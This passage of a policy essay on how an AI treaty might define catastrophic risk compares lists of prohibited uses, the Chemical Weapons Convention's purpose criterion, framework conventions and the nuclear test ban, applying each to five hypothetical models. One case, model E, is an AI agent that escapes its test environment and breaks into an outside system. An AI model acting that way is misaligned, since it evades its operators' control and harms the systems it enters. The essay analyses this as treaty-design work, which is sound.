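The order has had little legal effect so far because it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and that period ended on 28 November. The diplomatic effect may be larger. Bello reports that Washington has been pressing its partners to adopt the term "super intelligence", and that in October the International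 Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided the question by writing about "advanced intelligence technologies".

In Washington, a headline about banning "Super Intelligence" now suggests a ban on all AI. A treaty can give a word its own meaning, so an explicit definition would keep a ban on superintelligence from being legally interpreted that way, but it would not make the ban easier to defend there. Drafters could avoid the word and describe the prohibited systems by what they can do.

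Companies have also redefined their own thresholds. Bello recounts that Anthropic originally set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this wording on a very literal reading, though it thought the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. A party to a treaty could not rewrite a threshold alone, which is a good reason to put thresholds in a treaty. They would need careful wording, though, because a badly drawn threshold would be just as hard to correct.

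### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Arms control offers a model of narrow wording. In 1995 states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with corrective lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide missiles, and the ban does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate use. The protocol sets the threshold for blindness at visual acuity below 20/200 in both eyes.

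The words "specifically designed" keep the ban narrow, but they work because a weapon usually has a design purpose that can be inferred from its optics, power and manuals. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable purpose. A ban on systems "specifically designed" to create pathogens would cover a tool that a weapons laboratory built for that purpose but miss a general model with the same capability.

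Work on autonomous weapons under the same convention has taken much longer. States discussed them for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Part of the delay came from disagreement about what to regulate. In 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that "can select and engage a target" without human intervention, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute over whether to add "identify". Adding the word could narrow the definition, because a government could claim that a weapon was not covered if a person identified the target and the machine did everything else. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the group of government experts, included the word. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added a subparagraph to address the concern about narrowing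 and deleted the text defining "lethal".

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed to the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft report's definition workable and urged states not to narrow it.

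According to a United Nations transcript, the group understood the agreed phrase "specific group of targets" to mean one that military personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. It therefore covers a weapon sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, even though a human chose tanks as the category.

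For now this is a non-binding "characterisation" in an experts' report, and states may reopen it when they write the rules. Most states favour a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia are reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

### Dangers that nobody listed

The main objection to a list is that it omits whatever its drafters failed to foresee. This is a bigger problem for AI than for lasers. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas frontier AI has general abilities and operates in open-ended environments.

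Supporters can reply that states may extend the list later, and the convention on conventional weapons gives them some evidence. It began in 1980 with three protocols, and its parties added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and another on unexploded munitions in 2003. But they have added protocols mainly where no major power badly wanted to keep the weapon. Autonomous weapons are valuable to the armed forces that have them, and because the parties decide by consensus, any of those states can hold up a new rule.

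An AI treaty could adopt a faster procedure, but it would face the same conflict of interest, because the state that first acquires a dangerous new ability will have the most to lose from adding it to the list. Thirteen years is also a very long time in AI. If the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in that time. Extending the list is therefore a reasonable answer to dangers that give some warning and whose first occurrence the world can survive, but it does not help with an unlisted danger that is catastrophic the first time. A final item covering "any other use with catastrophic effects" would fill the gap, but developers could no longer be sure that unlisted uses are lawful, and providing that certainty was much of the reason for having a list.

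### The five test cases

A list of prohibited uses does not cover A, the large and harmless general model, until someone puts it to one of those uses. A ban on superintelligence would also not cover A unless it outperformed people on enough of the chosen tasks. Under the American definition, A, B, C and D already count as Super Intelligence.

Anyone who used B, the small model distilled from A, to develop a biological weapon would break the ban just as if they had used A, despite B's smaller size. However, a list of prohibited uses would not stop B's developer from publishing the weights. The wording in the *Global Call* goes further, because it would prohibit deploying a system that facilitates such weapons, but someone would first have to test B and find that it does.

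The biological item covers C if someone uses C to design a weapon. A ban on systems "specifically designed" for that purpose probably would not cover C, because its developer could show that it was built for vaccines. C is too specialised to count as superintelligence under either of the Future of Life Institute's definitions.

Lists deal with D, the merged model, better than compute thresholds do, because a prohibited use is prohibited whether or not anyone trained the model. But neither list prohibits merging, so the person who made D and gave it away might not have broken any rule.

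E, the escaped agent, is the hardest case for a ban on uses, because nobody chose to use it to enter the outside system. A ban on the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents might apply if an accidental escape counts as a release and the agent could disrupt critical infrastructure. The loss-of-control item seems a better fit, but in the ICT4Peace summary it covers only an "irreversible" loss, so it would not cover E if the operators regained control the next day. The article republished by GCSP suggests a separate list of incidents that companies would have to report, perhaps within 72 hours. The list includes "behaviors outside intended limits", which would cover E without proof that the escape was permanent.

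## Defining the risk by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, covers unforeseen dangers by treating every toxic chemical as a weapon by default, including those chemists have yet to discover, and exempting those intended for permitted purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. An AI treaty with the same structure could ban any system intended for mass killing, whatever its size or design, and its drafters would not have to predict which capabilities will turn out to be dangerous.

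### The wording of Article II

The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or OPCW, publishes the treaty text. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes. Such chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

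- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with a poisonous propellant
- law enforcement, including riot control, although the parties have long disputed whether this extends to chemicals that knock people out

*What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench, stresses that prohibition is the treaty's default. A government therefore needs a permitted purpose to keep a stock of a new nerve agent, even if the agent is not on any list.

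The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something to check besides intent. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not justify having ten tonnes. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this condition the "Principle of Consistency".

The Convention judges shells, bombs and spraying equipment by design rather than purpose. They count as chemical weapons only if they were "specifically designed" for that use, a phrase that also appears in the protocol on blinding lasers. A design test suits objects with one function, but a general AI model is more like a material with many uses, so a purpose test suits it better.

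### What the schedules are for

The convention also lists named chemicals and chemical families in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains important precursors with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry needs in larger amounts. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors visit the plants to check the declarations.

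The schedules guide inspections but do not limit the ban. Under Article II, they list chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures", and the annex that contains them states that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (quoted in The Trench). The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, but a Novichok intended as a weapon was already illegal.

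The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, credits the criterion with keeping the convention relevant as circumstances change. AI is likely to make this more important. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI tools will speed up the search for new chemicals, including future threats that the schedules may not capture. The criterion already covers those threats, while the schedules will always be somewhat behind.

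A list is still easier to apply than a purpose, and some governments prefer it. The Trench notes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose criterion. If enough states did the same, the ban would in practice cover only the listed chemicals, regardless of the annex's wording.

### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine shows how the criterion works for a substance that isn't on any schedule. Industry produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench, which makes any inspection scheme impossible. The negotiators also didn't expect anyone to choose it as a weapon again after the First World War.

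OPCW (2023) reported that its investigators had reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 named people. The organisation's director-general called the attack "a breach of international law". The investigators reached a similar finding about an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, which injured 35 named people (OPCW, 2026). For the Kafr Zeita case, they reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and published their report more than nine years after the attack.

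The purpose was easy to establish in this case, since dropping chlorine from a helicopter serves no peaceful use such as purifying water. The investigators spent most of their effort establishing what had happened and who had done it. They had no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance, which belongs to the convention's political bodies. In 2021, after an earlier report, the parties to the convention suspended Syria's right to vote.

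The criterion made the attacks illegal, but it did not prevent them or help anyone predict them. Inspections also missed some of Syria's other weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that a cache found after the fall of the Assad government included rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

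### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar criterion. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A stock's legality therefore depends on whether the holder can justify it rather than on the holder's motive, which is harder for outsiders to argue about. But the convention has no schedules and gives no international body a right to inspect. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

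The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The convention's definition clearly covered the programme, but nobody had the right to inspect Soviet sites. An AI treaty with only a purpose clause would have the same weakness, and model weights are much easier to hide than fermentation tanks.

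### An illustrative AI clause

Proposals that use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI have mostly borrowed its institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the convention's mix of transparency, verification and enforcement, which it considers workable even where harmful and legitimate uses look alike and production is easy to conceal. Syria's hidden bombs are a reason to doubt that this mix works against concealment. Miotti also drew on the convention's principles, but set the scope of his draft by compute rather than purpose.

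The clause below is an invented illustration of how a drafter might borrow the definition itself.

> 1. A prohibited AI system is any AI model that can materially contribute to mass death or comparable destruction, except where the person who develops, holds or uses it intends it for permitted purposes and its abilities, safeguards and scale of use fit those purposes.
> 2. Permitted purposes are (a) commercial, scientific, medical, educational and other peaceful purposes; (b) protection against the harms in paragraph 1; and (c) military purposes that do not depend on causing those harms.
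> 3. No party shall develop or supply software or equipment specifically designed to direct a model towards those harms.

The phrase "can materially contribute" replaces the Chemical Weapons Convention's toxicity criterion. Chemists can measure toxicity, but a model's abilities show up only in tests, so the phrase has all the problems of capability thresholds. Mistakes would do less harm, though, because a model that testers wrongly consider dangerous would remain lawful as long as its holder had a permitted purpose. The same allowance for permitted purposes lets the Convention define "toxic" so broadly.

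The military exception would be harder to negotiate. CNAS (2022), an American defence think tank, judged an absolute ban on military AI likely infeasible, so a treaty needs some exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention's exception works because the parties gave up chemical weapons altogether. Nuclear powers have not given up the ability to cause mass death, and they would read paragraph 2(c) as a ban on using capable models anywhere in nuclear planning. Drafters could avoid that dispute by replacing "mass death" with harms that states have already renounced, such as biological and chemical attack, and dealing with nuclear command separately.

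### What corresponds to types and quantities

The word "types" applies to AI better than "quantities" does. A company that says its model answers customers' questions would struggle to explain why it had trained the model on methods for making viruses spread more easily. Training data, the behaviour that training rewarded and the removal of safeguards are evidence of what kind of system the developer wanted.

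The term "quantities" is hard to apply to AI. Ten tonnes of nerve agent can kill far more people than ten grams, but one copy of a model's weights is as useful as a thousand. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computing available to run the model. This is a reasonable guide for attacks that need many AI agents working at once, such as a simultaneous assault on hundreds of power stations, but a poor one for design work. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours after its operators reversed the scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. If a pharmaceutical company ran such a model continuously for a month, those six hours would be about 0.8 per cent of the total, and the quantity of computing would look normal.

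### Whose purpose counts

A general AI model, like chlorine, has no purpose of its own. Under the convention, whether a batch of chlorine is a weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it, so a cylinder is lawful at a waterworks but a weapon on a bomber. Gill, who chaired the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, makes a similar point about software. *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* (Gill, 2021) argues that no digital tool is a weapon independent of its context, because police can use the same malware to stop a terrorist plot. This supports a purpose test over a list of forbidden programs.

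Gill also gives reasons to think such a test would be hard to enforce. People can copy and repurpose digital tools endlessly, and he sees no choke point like the separation of plutonium from spent fuel. His view now looks too pessimistic for training large models, because so few companies make the chips, but it still holds for copying an existing model.

Because weights can be copied, several people can also have different purposes for the same weights at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as systems that a supplier trains first and customers finish training with their own data. The supplier may have a peaceful purpose while one customer is building a weapon. The illustrative clause therefore refers to "the person who develops, holds or uses" the model. Without those words,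 one criminal among a million users could make a public chatbot a prohibited system.

The definition also needs the word "materially", to exclude AI systems that contribute only slightly to an attack. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (2025), a Harvard Sussex Program paper addressed to the convention's parties, says that AI is relevant beyond the laboratory, to the communication, transport and planning that an attacker might also need. A terrorist who asked a chatbot for the quickest road to a target would have a prohibited purpose, but the chatbot should not count as a weapon for contributing so little.

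### Showing intent

Inspectors would have to infer a holder's intentions from training records, instructions to the model, the staff's expertise and any attempt at concealment. A company could show most of this to its own government but would be much less willing to show it to a rival state.

Evidence of purpose is weakest when someone copies a model's weights. Copying leaves the original untouched, so nothing goes missing from the owner's stock as it would if someone stole chlorine, and the new holder's purpose may stay hidden until an attack. A lawful holder can also change purpose in a minute without altering the model. The OPCW's advisers expect a milder version of this problem in chemistry. They warn that automated and remote laboratories, which depend less on human expertise, could change the traditional signs of weapons work, and they recommend developing new indicators of AI misuse.

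States would find it easiest to disguise prohibited work as protective. A state that trains a model to find flaws in power-grid software can say it wants to defend its own grid, and that may be true. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the same excuse by confining most production of Schedule 1 chemicals to small amounts at a single supervised facility. An AI treaty could likewise require states to do the most dangerous defensive work at declared sites, under observation.

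Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, come closest to a purpose definition for AI, although they wrote theirs for American security policy and based it on the law of armed conflict. They define AI weaponization as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or its "objective immediate capability" to do so. They added the second criterion because intent is hard to prove and waiting for proof would not prevent harm. A system that can design new pathogens would count as weaponized, whatever its developer intended. To protect ordinary research, they exclude systems that would need substantial changes before they could cause harm, such as a crop-monitoring model that would have to be retrained to find military targets.

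The second branch solves the problem of proof by dropping the purpose test. It has no exception for permitted purposes, so a tool that finds unknown software flaws for a company to repair would also count as weaponized. The definition is also too broad for a catastrophe treaty because it includes psychological harm and any "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which Gupta and Reddie extend to logistics software. Their reasoning about intent is still sound, and it suggests that a treaty meant to prevent attacks as well as condemn them has to take capability into account somewhere.

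### Accidents and loss of control

The purpose criterion fits misuse, where somebody intends the harm, but it fits accidents badly. In 1984 gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under the convention's definition the gas would not have been a weapon, because the factory held it to make pesticide. States can accept that gap because other laws govern factory safety and a leak harms mainly the people nearby. AI has no comparable international safety law, and loss of control is one of the dangers that led governments to consider a treaty. A definition based on purpose could miss that danger, because the developer of a system that escapes its operators' control may have wanted only to cure diseases or sell software.

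Other cases fall between attack and accident. The OPCW advisers point out that people can undermine the convention through ignorance, lack of expertise or too much trust in automated results, as well as through malice. A student who follows a model's instructions and unknowingly makes something lethal has no prohibited purpose.

If drafters tried to save the purpose criterion by attributing a purpose to the AI system itself, inspectors would have to work out the system's goals from its behaviour, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. The treaty would still need a way to identify the person or state that had broken it.

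The consistency condition is a better starting point. Under Article II, the intention must be peaceful and the types and quantities of chemicals must be consistent with it. In the illustrative clause, a developer who gave an agent unrestricted internet access for a task that needed none could lose the exception, even if the intention was good. But the drafters would then have to specify which safeguards are adequate for which tasks, and that safety standard would work just as well without any mention of purpose.

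The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids the parties to develop superintelligence "by any means" in its first article, regardless of purpose. A medical charity that developed it would violate the article just as an army would. This approach is more logical than a definition based on purpose when the danger does not depend on anyone's intentions.

### A ban in two layers

The best reply to these objections is that the criterion never had to do all the work. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes how the parts of the convention fit together. The criterion states the ban, and the schedules direct the routine inspections, which are cooperative, not investigative. If one party suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the other may not refuse. An AI treaty could divide the work in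 the same way:

| Function | Chemical Weapons Convention | Possible AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| State the ban | Purpose criterion for all toxic chemicals | Purpose criterion for all models that could contribute to catastrophe |
| Direct routine checks | Schedules of named chemicals, and reporting by some other plants | Compute threshold and a list of dangerous abilities |
| Investigate suspicion elsewhere | Challenge inspection | Inspection on request at any data centre or laboratory |

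This design removes one of the worst features of a compute threshold. If the threshold goes out of date, inspectors look in the wrong places for a while, but the ban still covers the same conduct. A developer who trains a weapons model just below the threshold faces less scrutiny but still violates the ban. Developers of harmless models above the threshold only have to declare them and let inspectors check them. The drafters should copy the sentence from the chemical annex and state that the list and threshold do not define the ban, or some governments will treat them as the definition.

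Small models, like chlorine under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be covered by the ban but too common to inspect. Enforcement would depend on tip-offs, intelligence and challenge inspections, though no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A treaty can survive such weak enforcement if an undetected breach kills dozens of people, but the weakness is much harder to accept if one breach could start a pandemic. Drafters who fear that would also need direct controls on the most dangerous small models.

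The two layers do not solve loss of control either, unless the upper layer includes a second prohibition that applies regardless of the developer's intent. Inspectors could use the same threshold to target inspections for both prohibitions, because an inspector already in a data centre to look for weapons work can also check how the operator contains its agents.

### The five test cases

Model A, the large general model, is lawful under the illustrative clause because its developer and users have peaceful purposes. Under the two-layer design, the developer would still have to declare it. If a group used A to plan a biological attack, the group would break the ban, but A would remain lawful for everyone else.

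B falls under the ban if someone makes or uses it for an attack, as it would under a list of prohibited uses. Its developer could also struggle to meet the consistency condition. If the developer says that B is for customer service, inspectors can ask why it has kept most of A's skill in biology. Distillation may have transferred the skill along with everything else, which would show a lack of care but no hostile purpose.

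The criterion works best for C, a biological design model. C is a medical tool while a laboratory uses it to design vaccines, but it becomes a prohibited system as soon as someone uses the same weights to design a pathogen for release. Because C is far below any likely compute threshold, a routine inspector would probably miss the change unless the treaty listed biological design models by type.

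The clause covers D, the merged model, because it applies to anyone who "develops, holds or uses" a model and doesn't depend on a training run. The person who made D might have had no purpose beyond curiosity. Drafters would have to decide whether curiosity counts as "other peaceful purposes". If it does not, the default prohibition would apply to thousands of hobbyists who don't know that their models have dangerous abilities.

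The ban on misuse does not cover E, the agent that broke out of its test environment. Its developer was running a test, which is a peaceful and arguably protective purpose, and nobody intended the break-in. A government could argue that the containment did not fit the purpose of the test, but it would need a standard for adequate containment to prove it.

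## Agreeing on the aim first and the definition later

Even if drafters combined a purpose test with a compute threshold, they would still need separate wording for loss of control. States could first sign a text that records what they want to prevent and settle later which systems it covers, rather than delay the treaty until they find that wording. Balakrishnan's call for a UN framework convention on AI safety suggests this approach.

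David Manheim argues that states should agree on the aim of an AI treaty before they settle its definitions. He accepts that the treaty's technical content is unclear but doesn't think this should delay negotiations, because states with a clear shared aim tend to end up with strong treaties. In his view, negotiations can start from two questions: whether experts see a danger to every country, and whether states could verify and enforce restrictions. States work out the exact rules as they bargain, and many treaties let the parties update them after signature.

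Manheim's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put them all under international control. The Soviet Union shared the aim of preventing their production and use but proposed a different method, and neither plan succeeded. States later took on one part of the problem at a time, with a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and a series of limits on the largest arsenals. He argues that because governments broadly agreed on preventing nuclear war, they could work out what they needed each time a new concern arose.

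Manheim's counterexample is the Pandemic Agreement. Governments called for it in 2021 without agreeing on what it should do. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger supply chains or more attention to animal health. He thinks the agreement contains essentially no real commitments because nobody settled what the world would gain from it.

The nuclear record is better evidence for opening talks without a definition than for signing a treaty without one. Several nuclear treaties covered objects that inspectors or satellites could recognise, such as missile launchers. Progress was also slow, with seventeen years between the Baruch Plan and the first test ban, and Manheim concedes the world was lucky that nuclear weapons took so long to build.

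It is also hard to know in advance whether states share an aim or only a slogan. Preventing another Covid-19 probably looked like a clear aim in 2021. The aims in the AI declarations of autumn 2026 range from human control to wide availability, which resembles the pandemic talks more than the nuclear ones. Manheim's aim is much narrower, that nobody should build superintelligence until people are sure it is safe. But Washington now uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so even this aim needs some definition.

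### A general treaty with protocols to follow

A framework convention gives this approach a legal form. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe a convention that first sets out an aim, broad duties and a standing conference of the parties. Later agreements, called protocols, make the duties specific. The broad duties, however vague, bind states as soon as the convention enters into force.

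Villalobos and Maas think this approach suits AI because of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easiest to control early on, when its effects are hardest to foresee. Large treaties are also very difficult to amend, so a premature definition could stay in force for decades. Arguing over definitions first can also delay agreement, as it did in the 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons.

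However, protocols can take a long time. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention did. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, eleven years would be long enough for a developer to match model A without reaching even the lower threshold in MIRI's draft. The ozone treaties are more encouraging, since states concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention.

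To reduce the delay, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. The convention would cover AI broadly, set detailed duties where states already agree, and include basic verification from the start. It would leave disputed questions to later protocols, one of which might deal with safety and model evaluation. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. One duty they consider ready now is a ban on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might be misaligned or would be very easy to misuse. A drafter would still have to define "highly advanced", so the hybrid postpones less of the work of definition than it seems to. Its broad scope would also include subjects that a catastrophe treaty is meant to leave out.

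The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a design that leaves more for later. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would put only the aim, the principles and the basic institutions in the convention. Catastrophic risk would be the subject of an early protocol, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

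- negligible risk, with no common international restrictions
- manageable risk, which requires a licence under common standards
- tolerable risk, with development and use only in a joint international laboratory
- unacceptable risk, with a ban until adequate safeguards exist

A political council would decide how much risk each tier allows, and a scientific commission would assess which systems belong in each. States would therefore postpone the definition twice, first from the convention to the protocol and then from the protocol to the council.

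Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear plants as one possible guide. These plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the council allowed each AI system the same annual chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 systems with independent risks would have an almost 10 per cent chance of causing at least one over ten years (1 − 0.9999^1000). The council would need a far lower limit for a disaster that could kill millions, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring such risks are at an early stage.

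### A ban on explosions that does not define them

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, does not define its key term. Article I bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). When a member of the British parliament asked how the treaty defined a nuclear test, a minister replied that it did not (Hansard, 1999).

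A technical definition would have needed a limit on the energy released, and the nuclear powers disagreed about where to set it. They were arguing over hydronuclear experiments, which set off a very small nuclear chain reaction in a weapon design. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the Clinton administration at first counted anything up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent as "zero". UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the Pentagon wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons, more than 250,000 times as much. China feared that it lacked the technology for very small tests and wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy.

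In June 1995 India proposed a definition based on how the energy is released. As UNIDIR recounts, the wording would have permitted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which India opposed, and banned a kind of fusion experiment that India wanted to develop. Western diplomats ridiculed the text, and nobody took up India's offer to revise it.

By then most states without nuclear weapons rejected any threshold. They suspected that the nuclear powers would use small tests to improve their weapons, and some argued that permitted tests would make forbidden ones harder to detect. In August, after worldwide protests against French testing, France and the United States accepted a complete ban. The negotiators kept Australia's short wording, which contained no number to bargain over. *Avoiding the "Definition" Pitfall To a Comprehensive Test Ban*, published by a Stanford research centre, had recommended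 leaving the term without a precise definition as the best way to get a treaty.

The United States did not rely on the treaty's wording alone, however. *Article I*, its official analysis of the clause, calls a definition unnecessary and probably "problematic", but lists activities the United States considers lawful, including computer modelling, laser fusion and running reactors. It also explains that negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because preparations were too hard to define and verify. An AI treaty could not easily leave out preparation, because the equivalent is training a dangerous model, and by the time that model causes serious harm it may be too late to act.

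### Zero yield and the accusations

The treaty's supporters say the parties do share a definition, although it is not in the text. Under this "zero yield" standard, the ban covers any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows exponentially, but allows experiments that stay below that point. Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, cites sworn testimony from the chief American negotiator that Russia and the other nuclear powers had accepted the standard.

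In 2009 Republican appointees to a congressional commission complained that there was "no agreed definition". The full commission was split on ratification but recommended seeking clarification. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of tests that had produced a nuclear yield, and Russia denied the charge. The agency's director also said that Russia had not affirmed the zero-yield language, but Kimball shows that it had.

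In February 2026, a US official made a more specific accusation, saying that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called this groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. On the day of the alleged test, the network recorded two far smaller events, twelve seconds apart, but its data were not enough to determine their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

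The size of the test is also uncertain. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports an American estimate of 10 tons, which assumes that the device was packed tightly in hard rock. Exploding it in a large cavity in rock could weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a study Liang cites, so the same signal could have come from a test of 200 to 400 tons.

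A definition in the treaty would have taken one argument away from Russia's accusers, but it would have done little to settle the Chinese case. China denies testing at all, and the United States charges that China hid a test because it knew the treaty forbade it. On-site inspections could help to resolve this dispute over what happened, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, eight of those states have never ratified it, including the United States and China, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

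Meanwhile, the suspicion is weakening the ban. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Ford, a former senior arms control official who finds the charges against China credible, supports very small American tests in response.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic could conclude that no definition of catastrophic AI risk will last, so postponing one would only delay the failure. Better training methods undermine compute thresholds, and test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. The wording of thresholds changes too, as when Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold soon after a model had met it as literally written.

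The sceptic also objects to leaving the term undefined, because it would then either restrict nothing or expand without limit. If each government interprets "unacceptable risk" for itself, it can declare its own companies' models acceptable. Villalobos and Maas warn of "empty institutions" and of states that ratify a vague convention but refuse the protocols that would give it substance. If an international body interprets the term, the term could keep expanding. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators rely on the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range when the science is uncertain. If estimates for a model ran from one in a million to one in a hundred, regulators would use one in a hundred and could ban a great deal on that basis.

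The test ban is some evidence against both predictions. No signatory has openly tested since 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have, but none of them had signed. The term has not expanded to cover laboratory work, although Indonesia wanted to ban laboratory tests and simulations. The treaty is not the only reason for the restraint in testing, since the nuclear powers had also declared voluntary moratoria.

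The comparison is of limited use for AI. A chain reaction either grows or dies out, so physicists from rival countries can agree on where the line is even if the treaty omits it. Researchers know of no similar point at which an AI model becomes catastrophic. The sceptic is therefore probably right about a ban that depends on an undefined term, unless the treaty gives some body the power to settle its meaning. The sceptic's argument is much weaker against duties to report incidents or consult other governments, because a state that interprets those duties too broadly loses little.

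### Deciding whether to ratify

A government should first check which duties would bind it immediately. If the convention only requires it to share information and negotiate protocols, it can reasonably ratify without a definition. It also has a reason to join early, because most protocols are open only to parties to the convention, and states that haven't joined may have little say in writing them.

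A ban on "unacceptable" systems is different because the United States or China could be accused of breaching it before anyone had agreed on what "unacceptable" meant. A state with no advanced AI industry gives up little by accepting such a ban, but either of these two would have good reason to insist on a provisional threshold until the first protocol is ready, and on a right to refuse later definitions.

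Any state could also ask for a list of agreed examples of what the treaty does and does not cover. The American list of lawful nuclear activities did this for one country. A list signed by all parties would be harder to dispute than speeches and testimony. Inspections should not wait for every major power to ratify, or the parties may spend decades arguing about events that nobody can examine.

### The five test cases

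Under a framework convention alone, none of the five cases has a settled status. Under CIGI's protocol, the commission would have to place each model in a tier. It would probably rank A, the large general model, above B, the small one distilled from it, if it relied on training compute, but it might put them in the same tier if it relied on tests of dangerous skills. The proposal is not limited to general-purpose models, so it could cover C, the biological design model. It could also cover D, the merged model, if merging counts as development.

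E, the escaped agent, is the closest of the five to a nuclear test, because it is an event that leaves traces. But two governments could agree on every fact about the escape and still disagree about whether it showed an unacceptable risk.

Negotiators could use such cases early on to find out whether they share an aim. If two governments both say that humans must keep control of AI, but only one wants the treaty to cover E, they disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Postponing the definition would only hide that disagreement.

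## Writing loss of human control into law

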